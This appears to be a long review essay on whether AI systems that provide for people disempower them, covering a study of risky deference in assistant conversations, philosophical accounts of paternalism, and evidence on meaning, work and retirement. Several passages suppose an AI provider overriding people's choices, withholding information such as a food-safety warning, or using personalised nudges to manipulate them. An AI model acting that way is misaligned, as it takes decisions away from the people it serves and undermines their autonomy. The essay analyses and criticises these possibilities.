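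In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) think that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, to use their example, is not disempowered. By this standard, a family could safely forget how to mend a roof as long as somebody or something reliably mends it, but not how to tell whether it is being treated well.

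### When people let an AI assistant decide

Sharma and colleagues used this idea to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. To avoid having people read the conversations, they had another version of Claude rate each one for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, would leave moral judgements to the AI, or would hand over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values. In tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's on a four-point scale.

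Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Handing over actions is closest to what an AI provider would do. In the clearest cases, users asked what to write to a partner or an employer, received a complete message and appeared to send it unchanged. Some told the assistant that they could not think for themselves. A few later regretted a message they had sent and told the assistant "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, about 1 in 5,500. The true figure is probably higher, because they looked at each conversation separately, and people who regret a message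 have little reason to tell the assistant.

In self-determination theory's terms, these users were not controlled from outside. They asked for the help, and many were pleased with it. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, since many of these users had already noticed the mistake.

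The high ratings may mean that people like being told what to do at the time but suffer for it later, or that many want to defer to someone else, as some participants did in the experiments on paying to avoid a choice. The ratings can't settle this, because each covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to use their own judgement. They show that a provider could get high ratings from people while making them less able to act on their own values.

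The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk of these patterns also rose from late 2024 to late 2025, but stayed below 10%. New versions of Claude came out around the time of the sharpest increase, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Rates also rose within the kinds of conversation where risks were highest, so a shift towards more personal topics cannot fully explain the increase.

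These users still had jobs, shops and friends, and could close the chat whenever they liked, so we can learn little from their conversations about what happens when an AI system also supplies housing and food. But the conversations do suggest that people would most readily hand over decisions about matters like a quarrel with a partner, which are the decisions they most need to make themselves.

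## When providing for someone is paternalistic, and why that is thought wrong

Someone who asks an AI assistant what to write to her partner has at least invited its help, but an AI provider might choose her dinner, her flat and her doctor without being asked. Many people would call this paternalistic, and most of them would mean it as a criticism. Philosophers define paternalism differently, though, and only some definitions cover giving someone a free box of food.

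### Three definitions

Arguably the best-known definition is Gerald Dworkin's, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). On his account, one party acts paternalistically towards another if:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
- the person has not consented to it, and
- the party does it only because it believes that this will be good for the person.

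Other philosophers think there can be paternalism without interference. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* describes two of their definitions. For Seana Shiffrin, people act paternalistically when they assume their judgement is better than someone else's and substitute it in a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. For Quong, they do so when they try to benefit someone because they doubt that person's ability to look after their own interests, even if that person had all the relevant information.

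| Arrangement | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| Cash | Not paternalistic | Usually not | Not paternalistic |
| Mixed | Not paternalistic, since the family can still buy other food | Paternalistic if the provider picks the food because it thinks it knows better | Paternalistic if the provider doubts that the family would shop sensibly |
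| Complete provision | Paternalistic if the provider stops people from buying and selling for their own good | As above, but for nearly every decision | As above, but for nearly every decision |

A weekly food box takes nothing away from the family, so Dworkin's definition doesn't cover it. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, points out that the same is true of most welfare programmes, which give people things instead of restricting them. But he also gives an example of treating someone rather like a child without restricting her freedom. He imagines that his sister, who drinks a lot of soda, is coming to stay. He doesn't trust her to make good decisions about soda, so he stocks the pantry with food she likes but keeps no soda in the fridge.

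Arguably, the food box does interfere with the family if they were entitled to cash, just as someone who owes you $50 limits your freedom by repaying you with a bookshop gift card. MacKay considers this circular as an argument for a basic income, because supporters of a basic income appeal to paternalism to show that people are entitled to cash. The argument would work better if every citizen owned a share of a public wealth fund, because a provider that paid the family's dividend in food would be withholding money that already belonged to them.

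Complete provision can involve interference even without such an entitlement. A provider that bans resale, or stops anyone from opening a shop, because it thinks people would buy the wrong things meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism unless those people have agreed to the ban. If the grocers close for lack of customers, the family has just as little choice, but nobody has interfered.

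### Why the provider's reasons matter

For Shiffrin and Quong, whether a food box is paternalistic depends on why the provider sends it. Under MacKay's test, a policy is paternalistic only if distrust of the recipients is a principal reason for it and its supporters would not have backed it without that distrust. A government might send food because it has a duty to see that everyone eats, because goods are cheaper to provide than cash, or because the local shops are empty. None of these reasons implies that recipients would spend money badly. Kenya's restrictions on refugees' food money were not paternalistic by this test either, since they came from a fear of terrorism.

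Quong's condition about information matters for an AI that knows more than the people it serves. Suppose it learns that this week's salmon is contaminated and sends the family chicken instead. It has not questioned their judgement, since they would presumably have switched too if they had known. But it could also have told them. If it keeps quiet because it expects them to eat the salmon anyway, it is acting on distrust of their judgement. Superior information is a better excuse when there is no time to explain, or when the explanation would be too complicated to follow.

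Providing for someone can be paternalistic even when the provider correctly predicts what they want. Begon describes a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient would refuse surgery, and so operates before she wakes up. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. Similarly, whether a provider acts paternalistically in delivering dinner early can depend on whether it does so to save everyone time or to avoid hearing what people want.

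### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict competent adults only to prevent harm to others. In *Paternalism*, an essay that predates his encyclopedia entry of the same title, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one about consequences and one about the value of free choice.

The argument about consequences starts from the claim that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any official does, and care more about how their lives turn out. An official who overrules them will therefore usually make things worse, so society does best if it never overrules adults in matters that concern only themselves.

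A benevolent AI provider would weaken both parts of the opening claim, because it cares how people's lives go and might know some of their interests better than they do. Its predictions could still often be wrong. The conclusion is also too strong, because even if interference usually fails, we could allow it in the cases where it works, provided we could identify them in advance. Officials may be too bad at identifying these cases for exceptions to be worthwhile, but an AI system might be better. Dworkin concludes that arguments of this kind can establish only a presumption against paternalism.

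Mill could argue that deciding for oneself is part of a good life, so a provider that picks a better dinner for someone also takes something away from them. He thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. Whether the provider has made the person better off is therefore partly a question of values, which data about health or income can't settle.

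Mill also thought that choosing develops character. Like Tocqueville, he expected people's judgement and self-control to weaken if they let others decide for them. This argument applies however well informed the AI is. If anything, people have less reason to practise choosing when the provider is more reliable.

But the argument only supports giving people enough practice at making choices, which doesn't require leaving every choice to them. A teenager who spends a month's money on shoes may learn something from it, but someone who takes a fatal dose of medicine has no chance to learn. A provider could keep control of the few choices where one mistake is disastrous and hand back the rest.

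An AI system could also take Mill's concern for character too far. Shiffrin counts it as paternalistic to refuse to help someone put up shelves because you think learning carpentry would be good for them and don't trust them to learn it without a push. By the same reasoning, an AI system would be paternalistic if it refused to cook for people so that they would learn to do it themselves, however much they learned.

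### Whether a prediction can insult someone

Many philosophers now think that paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. This argument does not depend on whether the provider knows best. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, sets out Quong's version in four steps:

1. Paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's reasoning, willpower or ability to manage emotions.
2. To judge someone in this way is to deny that they have equal moral status, or to diminish their status.
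3. It is wrong to do either.
4. So paternalism is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

Turner argues that having a low opinion of people's abilities doesn't imply denying their moral status. People have equal moral status whether or not they are good with money, and everyone makes mistakes. If the evidence shows that a man can't resist gambling, it's hard to see how believing this could wrong him. Turner thinks the real danger is to social status, because people tend to look down on those who seem unable to run their own lives.

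Turner also distinguishes two claims a paternalist might make, one to expertise ("I know better than you what is good for you") and one to superiority ("I run my life better than you run yours"). He thinks the offence lies mainly in the claim to superiority, which a state can't make because it has no life of its own to run ("The state doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts"). Officials can look down on the people they govern, but they can also pass a seat-belt law without doing so.

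Turner's argument is about states, but it seems to apply to current AI systems too. An AI provider doesn't diet or pay rent, so it can't be better than Mara at resisting temptation. If it estimates a 60% chance that she will run out of money before the end of the month, that is no more insulting than a doctor's estimate of her risk of heart disease.

She has more reason to object if the provider acts on the number by sending her food instead of cash. If it does the same to 100 people with her score, and the score is accurate, about 40 of them would have managed well with cash. People must also have decided that a 60% risk was enough, or that a machine could set the threshold. If sending the food is an insult, the government or company that adopted the policy is responsible for it.

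These people may not think badly of Mara. The engineers may have cared only about accuracy, and the ministers only about cost. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that this need not matter, because actions can express something that nobody intended. A father might give his daughter a business suit, thinking she will like it. If she has never wanted a life in which she would need one, the gift implies that she has chosen her life badly. Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong when it expresses an insult of this kind. He also thinks that what an action expresses depends partly on what else could justify it. Mara's box would be less insulting if the provider could point to a shortage of fresh food in her area.

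Cornell also thinks that a single forceful intervention can be harmless between people who otherwise respect each other, whereas constant gentle correction can express a general lack of respect. Complete provision by an AI would be constant, so it could express that lack of respect even if it never involved force.

Personalised provision may be more insulting than a general law. Turner argues that a seat-belt law assumes only that some drivers would otherwise be careless, so it does not single anyone out. But a provider that gives cash to one family and a food box to the family next door singles out a household, and the neighbours can see it. Quong thinks that individual treatment can be more respectful if it rests on detailed knowledge of the person, as a friend's might. A provider could act on such knowledge and keep its judgement private, but the family could still find out and resent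 it.

Begon also describes philosophers whose objection to paternalism doesn't depend on insult. They accept that distrust of someone's choices may be justified, but think that a competent adult's autonomy rules out acting on that distrust. On this view, the provider would not be entitled to withhold Mara's cash even if it could predict perfectly that she would overspend. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) objects that such accounts fail to explain why paternalism is wrong. They are also hard to reconcile with the common belief that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it.

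### The case for overruling people

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, defends forcing adults to do what is good for them. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't listen to a warning, most of us would grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary mistakes are similar. Psychologists and behavioural economists have found that people often reason badly, and that giving them the facts doesn't always help. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite warnings and high prices, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, increase compulsory saving and limit personal debt.

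Conly argues that it shows no respect to stand by while people ruin their lives through errors they will regret. She finds no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable interference, so she would weigh each rule's benefits against its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of restriction. A capable AI could improve this balance, for example by refusing only the loans that would lead to ruin instead of banning credit for everyone. But the same test counts against complete provision. Choosing a family's curtains for them prevents no serious harm, so even a small burden outweighs the benefit.

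Conly wants an elected government to make these rules. She argues that people's weaknesses don't justify giving one group power over another, because everyone has the same ones. An AI provider might not have them, so anyone who extends her argument to AI needs a different reason for keeping power with elected humans.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's nudges are a milder alternative. A nudge influences people "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and they must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that someone has to arrange the options, so the arrangement might as well help people.

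A food box would be a nudge if the family could exchange it for cash at the press of a button. Under complete provision, the box could not be a nudge because the family would have nothing to exchange it for. Nudges by an AI also make an old worry about manipulation more serious, because an AI could learn which wording each person finds hardest to refuse, whereas a cafeteria displays its fruit in the same place for everyone.

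A further defence allows interference only with people's means, not with their ends. If a couple say they want to buy a house but spend everything they earn, the provider could put some of their money aside. If they don't want a house, it should leave them alone. Conly's argument is largely of this type, since she wants to help people reach their own goals. But means and ends are often hard to separate. Eating at home would help the couple save, but eating out with friends may be part of the life they want. Some people also value being impulsive, so a provider that corrected their rash purchases would be overriding one of their ends.

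### Two replies from economists

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners don't know enough to correct people's mistakes. They would have to know what a person really wants, how strong each bias is, and what the person already does about it. Biases can also offset each other. A man who gives too little weight to his future health may also exaggerate the danger of sugar, and so eat about the right amount. A provider that corrects only his fear of sugar makes him worse off. Rizzo and Whitman also expect small interventions to lead to larger ones, because the lines between them are vague. Conly agrees that the lines are vague, but takes this as a reason to stop looking for them.

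An AI with detailed records could probably overcome part of this lack of knowledge. Robert Sugden's objection, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is harder to answer. He doubts that each of us has a consistent set of true preferences beneath our mistakes. Suppose a woman orders salads on Sunday for the week ahead, and on Friday wants cake. The provider can record both choices, but it can't tell from the records which is the mistake. Sugden concludes that we should give people opportunities to get what they want at the time, instead of trying to work out what they would want if they were perfectly rational.

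He may be right about cake, but his objection is less convincing about cigarettes or gambling, where many people consistently say over years that they wish they could stop. The case for paternalism is strongest when people call their own choices mistakes, but then the provider can usually ask whether they want help.

### Agreeing to be managed

If MacKay's sister asks him to keep soda out of the house because she doesn't trust herself, he is not being paternalistic when he does so. Likewise, an AI is not being paternalistic if it plans all of a family's meals at the family's request. For Shiffrin, refusing such a request can itself be paternalistic. If people ask not to have certain options because they find choosing overwhelming or fear temptation, someone who gives them those options anyway to improve their character is overriding their judgement. This is why giving cash is only "usually"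 free of paternalism on her definition.

But accepting a benefit is not the same as consenting. MacKay notes that people may take what a programme offers because they have no alternative. For consent, he requires a public act of authorisation, such as voting for the policy in a referendum. Liking the policy, or being willing to agree if asked, is not enough. So an AI provider that correctly predicted Mara would say yes would still not have her consent.

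A referendum would also impose one group's wishes on the other, since Freundt and colleagues found that some people pay to choose and others pay to avoid choosing. Asking each household separately would avoid this.

People can also change their minds. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A lifelong contract that let a provider make all of someone's decisions would raise a similar objection, even if it kept him comfortable. But if people could cancel at any moment, a gambler could cancel just when he most needed the restriction. A waiting period of a few days would be a reasonable compromise, as long as he had cash and working shops to return to.

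### Why givers want control

People who give goods often want to influence how others live. In *Directed Giving* (Batista, Silverman and Yang, 2013), 239 customers of a small-loans bank in Mozambique's capital divided money between themselves and the person closest to them outside their household, often a sibling or friend. The sums were large, usually 300 or 1,200 meticais (about $11 or $44), and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision per customer.

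| What the giver could send | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| Cash only | 39.6% |
| Cash, or goods that the giver picked | 45.1% |
| Cash, or goods that the recipient picked from a catalogue | 43.6% |

Letting people give goods made them more generous, and had a larger effect than tripling the value of every gift, which raised the share they gave by only 2.4 percentage points. Givers were almost as generous when recipients chose the goods from a catalogue that left out things givers might disapprove of, such as alcohol and tobacco. Batista and colleagues conclude from this that givers mainly wanted to prevent bad uses of the money. Many givers also said they wanted control over how the recipient used the gift.

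Paternalism can leave recipients with more. When givers picked the goods, they sent 25.9% of their money as cash and 19.2% as goods. When they could give only cash, they sent 39.6%. Recipients therefore came out ahead on average if they valued the goods at 71% or more of their price. If voters feel the same way, they might pay for a more generous welfare system if it supplies food and housing rather than cash. But these givers were close to the recipients and were spending a windfall, so taxpayers may feel differently about giving to strangers.

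In an experiment published in 2021, Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels had some participants decide which options strangers could choose from. Each option was a set of payments at different dates. These participants often removed the options that favoured earlier payment, believing that this helped, although they could have given advice instead. They also did this when all the payments were far in the future and there was no immediate money to tempt anyone. They acted as if they wanted others to live up to their own ideals, and were not mainly protecting others from temptations that they struggled with themselves.

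An AI provider could pick up the same habit if it learned what is good for people from its trainers' judgements. It might then sincerely try to help a cheerful spendthrift by making him live like a careful saver.

### What AI researchers propose

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively help people flourish, not just avoid harming them. They recognise that this aim could become paternalistic. A system might hide assumptions about the good life, push everyone towards a few values and present this as kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. One user could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another could choose one that encourages healthier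 habits.

This handles the choice of ends better than the choice of means. A man who asks his assistant to help him get fit has authorised some encouragement, but probably not locking his fridge. Laukkonen and colleagues also want both individuals and communities to decide what AI systems aim for, which leaves open what happens to someone who disagrees with their community.

London and Heidari, whose test of assistance depends on a person's own goals, treat unjustified paternalism as one way an attempt to assist someone can fail. Both proposals are easiest to apply to assistants, which people can usually switch off or replace. A provider of housing and food could also ask for consent, but a family with nowhere else to live would find it much harder to refuse.

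## Meaning when needs are met without one's own effort

A family could agree to everything an AI provider did for them and still wonder what purpose their lives had. Philosophers usually distinguish a meaningful life from a happy one. A nurse may do work that matters but rarely enjoy it, and a man who watches television all day may be content with a life that seems rather empty. The worry is that everyone's life would become more like that man's if an AI met all their needs.

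John Maynard Keynes warned in 1930 that solving the problem of scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose" (cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In an American poll cited by Chan and colleagues, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

The argument has four steps:

1. A meaningful life requires achieving something, or contributing something to others.
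2. An achievement or contribution must be difficult, and its result must depend on the person's own efforts.
3. Under complete provision, nothing depends on people's own efforts, because the provider would supply it anyway.
4. So people living under complete provision can't have meaningful lives.

### Whether meaning requires doing anything

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank could believe she was writing a great novel. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later reversed the question by telling students to imagine they were already living in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, close to half chose to stay, so some of the reluctance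 to plug in may be attachment to the life one already has.

Even if Nozick is right about the experience machine, his argument doesn't apply to a household under complete provision, because the parents really love each other and the child really learns to swim. It would apply if the provider secretly corrected the wrong notes in Mara's recordings, so that she thought she was a much better guitarist than she was. It doesn't show that anything is wrong with real goods that someone else provides, such as a dinner somebody else cooked.

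According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world. In *Deep Utopia*, a 2024 book about life after AI has solved our practical problems, Nick Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton (2024) notes in a review of the book that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend the view that appreciation is enough against its rivals. The view is plausible in some cases. A woman who is too ill to do anything for anyone, but who delights in her grandchildren and in Schubert, has surely not lost all meaning in her life. But she also raised a family, and a life spent only appreciating things from birth would seem to lack something that hers has.

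### Difficulty without necessity

Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), analyses an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about some product. The product need not be worth anything in itself. Someone who climbs a mountain has achieved something even if nobody benefits from her reaching the top. If Bradford is right, an AI that provides for people still leaves them plenty to achieve, because they can do difficult things that nobody needs them to do.

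Bernard Suits thought that people whose needs were all met without effort would have only games left to play. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply everything on request, so that even carpentry and science become games, because the house and the answer are already available. He considered this an ideal life. But his book ends with a vision of people who can't bear the thought that their lives are only games and persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones.

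In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that automation threatens meaning by cutting the link between what people do and what happens in the world, though he still defends a future devoted largely to games. In such a future, people could take on challenges as difficult as they liked, but they would find it harder to contribute anything that others needed.

Need makes effort matter to somebody, but that is a poor reason to preserve the need. If a woman walks the length of a marathon every day to fetch water, her walk matters far more to her family than a marathon runner's race does to anyone. Yet hardly anybody would deny her a tap to keep the walk meaningful. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that preventing suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because that meaning would end once there were no more victims to help.

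### What stronger minds would leave for people to do

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and he thinks people could live well by developing a culture of hobbies, sport, art and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", even effort outside work is pointless because, for instance, tiny robots could train people's muscles while they slept and AI could write new skills into their brains.

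Complete provision is closer to shallow redundancy. People's material needs wouldn't depend on their own efforts, but other parts of their lives would. An AI provider can send Mara a guitar and an excellent teacher, but she still has to practise. Her fitness, knowledge and friendships also depend on what she does.

Yudkowsky thinks people could still lose something important. His essay discusses the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society run by superintelligent machines called Minds. Its citizens have immensely complicated games, but the results have no lasting consequences for their lives. When they want something, they ask a Mind how to get it. Some do good works in less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that work better and faster. In Yudkowsky's view, "the humans need to be needed", and giving them "cute little roles" won't satisfy that need. He would either keep superintelligent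 minds out of the areas where people compete and make their own future, or create people with different emotions.

But some contributions depend on who makes them. If Mara's father is in hospital, a robot may nurse him and even talk with him better than she can, but it can't give him a visit from his daughter. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes similar cases from Bostrom's book, such as carrying out a dead grandmother's last wish. It also mentions a stranger idea, in which one person vows to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will help somebody. The blogger finds this gimmicky, and adds that people would still have to settle political questions about how to live together.

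However capable machines became, a daughter could still visit a sick parent and a citizen could still vote. But for someone who was a superb plumber and never had much to say when visiting the sick, these may be poor substitutes for work.

### A rescuer who is always there

*Book Review* points out that people who climb Everest could already take a helicopter, but this doesn't make the climb feel pointless to them, because they want to reach the top on foot. A safety rope doesn't make a climb pointless either, since the climber still has to make every move.

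Rescue is a bigger problem for people who want real danger. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines would not come to help. But suppose a man falls into a crevasse in one of these zones and screams that he has changed his mind. A provider that left him to die would hardly be benevolent, but saving him would show every later climber that the danger wasn't real. He and the provider could agree on a rule beforehand, though it would be hard to keep to it once he was begging for rescue.

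An easy shortcut can also discourage people. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of students learning to program, six students who had been strongly motivated said their effort felt less worthwhile because they knew AI could complete the assignment. One said AI use "makes everything feel like more of a waste of time". Others found programming more enjoyable with AI because it was less tedious.

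Chess players seem to have less trouble with this. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. A chess player wants to win with her own moves, so a computer's better move is no use to her. But a student who mainly wants a good grade can get it with a program that a machine wrote. A provider is therefore most likely to take the meaning out of effort that people put up with for the result. Much of what people do in an ordinary week is effort of this kind, including work they are later proud of.

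### What people lose with a job

The philosophical argument is about meaning, but most of the evidence is about satisfaction and health. Much of it comes from people who lost paid work. Studies of plant closures are especially useful because everyone at the plant loses their job, whatever their health or ability. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study by Browning and Heinesen (2012), in which workers who lost their jobs this way were 79% more likely to die in the year of the closure, and still 11% more likely to die 20 years later. If 20 in every 10,000 would otherwise have died in that first year, about 36 would have died after a closure.

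Denmark has generous unemployment benefits, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this. But money matters too. Another study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers, who have stronger safety nets.

Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because the unemployed replaced work with more enjoyable activities. But the unemployed reported being much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A provider that monitored only people's moods could miss this loss.

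The social psychologist Marie Jahoda offered an explanation based partly on her research in Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its main employer around 1930. She called a job's obvious purpose, providing an income, its manifest function. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists five other benefits she thought a job provided, which she called latent functions.

| Latent function | How a job provides it | What could provide it under complete provision |
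|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Shifts and deadlines | Classes, rehearsals and matches |
| Social contact | Colleagues and customers | Clubs and neighbours |
| Required activity | Somebody expects you at nine | A team or band that can't start without you |
| Status and identity | Being a plumber or a teacher | Whatever other people come to admire |
| Collective purpose | Other people need what you produce | Hard to replace, if machines produce it better |

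*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier studies and found that employed people reported more of all five benefits than unemployed people did. People outside the labour force, including retirees and students, were in between. So people can get some of these benefits without having or seeking a job. Chan and colleagues also cite an Australian study of unemployed people in which financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and activity did not.

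### Paying refugees to work or to do nothing

These comparisons can't fully separate the loss of work from the loss of income. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that separated the two among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who were not legally allowed to take formal jobs. For two months, one group worked about three days a week, walking through their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. A second group got the same money just for answering a weekly survey, and a third got only a small fee for the survey.

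Compared with the third group, the workers improved by 0.21 on an index of mental wellbeing that included depression, stress and self-worth. Those who received the money without the job improved by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. About three-quarters of these would do so even if they had to give up an easier activity that paid around $2.50, roughly what a participant had in savings.

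Workers came to feel more valuable to their families. The other group brought home just as much money, so having earned it seems to have made the difference. The job did not improve wellbeing by changing how people spent the rest of their day, and there was little sign that company or serving the community explained the effect.

The researchers created these jobs for the experiment, so the camp would have managed without them. Even so, the results may not count against Yudkowsky's claim that supplied roles can't give people what they need, because the refugees may have believed the work was useful. The trial didn't test whether the work would have helped people who knew a machine could do it instantly. The refugees also had little else to do, spending about eight hours a day resting or idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other settings.

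### Choosing to stop

Retirees show that people can stop working without becoming unhappy. In the American surveys that Chan and colleagues review, over 90% were satisfied with their lives. In a study by Wang (2007), about 70% of retirees stayed roughly as content as before, around 25% became less content and then recovered, and about 5% became steadily happier. But the study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, which may make retirement look better than it is.

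According to Chan and colleagues, people who retired voluntarily have better mental and physical health than those who feel they were forced out. This holds in several countries, even after researchers adjust for earlier health and income. In *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data*, MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) studied 2,080 recent Canadian retirees, 28% of whom felt they were forced out.

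It is hard to be sure that choice itself explains this. For example, Hansson, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Retirement as risk or relief?*, asked Swedish retirees whether they had chosen when to retire or had felt forced to by their health, their employer or something else. Someone who retired because of a bad back may be worse off because of the pain as well as the lost choice, and statistical adjustments may not fully separate the two.

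A study of mothers by Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar (2017) makes illness a less likely explanation. The mothers' wellbeing depended mainly on whether they were doing what they wanted, not on whether they had jobs. Those who stayed at home but wished to work did worst, even compared with those who wished to be at home but had to work for the money. Although unhappy people may be more likely to want a different life, these findings are still evidence against the idea that paid work is good for everyone.

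Given the choice, most people keep working. In Swedish and American studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners continued to work. The average prize in the Swedish study was under $400,000, which is hardly enough for a young person to retire on. But in one American study, those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners often used the money to take time off or shorten their hours. Those who found their jobs rewarding, or thought of work as central to who they were, were more likely to stay.

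*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a third of those with jobs valued their work for its own sake, and they were spread evenly across income groups and between office and manual jobs. Retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but often increases it for those leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy.

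*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that machines mainly threatened less satisfying jobs in data from 2013, but not in data from 2023, because generative AI can also do many tasks in jobs that people find meaningful. If AI takes over teaching as well as packing boxes, fewer people will be relieved to lose their work.

### Feeling that one ought to work

Some of the harm of unemployment comes from other people's expectations. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) tested this with German survey data on people who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They had no work before or after retiring, but once they retired, nobody expected them to work.

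| Situation before retiring | Number of people | Life satisfaction before (0 to 10) | Life satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Long-term unemployed | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* estimates that retiring raised the happiness of a typical unemployed man with a partner by about 0.3 points, or nearly 0.7 if he had been looking for work. Some of the gain may have been relief at no longer having to apply for jobs. The unemployed group's incomes also rose by about 6% when they retired, but the gain remained when the researchers adjusted for income and health. It was clear among men, whereas women gained mainly if they had also been unemployed earlier in life.

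Many of these people had little choice about when to retire, because German rules required unemployed people on certain benefits to take a pension as soon as they qualified. Retiring still made them more satisfied, so choosing when to retire can't have been essential to that improvement. But they had accepted retirement, since the researchers counted only people who said they didn't intend to work again.

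A larger European study, *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022), followed unemployed men in ten countries as they passed the earliest age at which people like them could draw a state pension. Depression among these men fell by 23 percentage points on average, although they had not retired and still had no job or pension. The effect grew as more men of their age retired. There was no such effect among employed men, who already did what society expected; disabled men, whom nobody expected to work; or women, who were less likely to have jobs in those generations. The researchers also tested whether greater financial security explained the result and found no evidence that it did.

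If expectations do this much damage, complete provision might be easier to live with than unemployment is now, because nobody could look down on a neighbour for being out of work if everyone was. Andrew Clark's research in Britain, which Hetschko and colleagues cite, found that unemployed people were less unhappy in regions where more people were unemployed. During a transition, though, some people would still have jobs, and those without them might feel worse than they would once nobody worked.

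### How much activity people need

Volunteering can replace some of what people get from a job. In studies of older adults that Chan and colleagues review, volunteers had better health, greater satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of purpose. The benefits appeared with as little as one hour a week, and more than two hours added little. If that applied to everyone, people could get much of the non-financial value of work in two hours a week instead of 40. But healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and most of these studies were not randomised.

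The benefits of volunteering were greater when volunteers felt appreciated. People might appreciate an hour of clumsy help less if a robot could have done the job in a minute. A provider could leave some tasks to people, but those people would know it had done so on purpose. Visiting, coaching children or singing in a choir should be less vulnerable to this problem, because human company is part of what people want from them.

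Two hours a week may also be too little to keep people mentally sharp. Rohwedder and Willis (2010) compared countries with different pension rules and concluded that early retirement lowers cognitive ability, and later studies in Britain and the United States found the same effect. This is some support for Tocqueville's prediction that unused abilities would decline, though memory tests don't measure whether people can still run their own lives.

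### Making things for oneself

We can't learn much from research on paid work about cooking, sewing or growing food, where people use what they make and have no boss. People often value things more when they have made them themselves. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely asked some people to assemble a plain storage box and others to inspect one already assembled. The builders offered an average of 78 cents for their box, and the inspectors offered 48. In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs, and valued their own clumsy efforts almost as highly as others valued an expert's.

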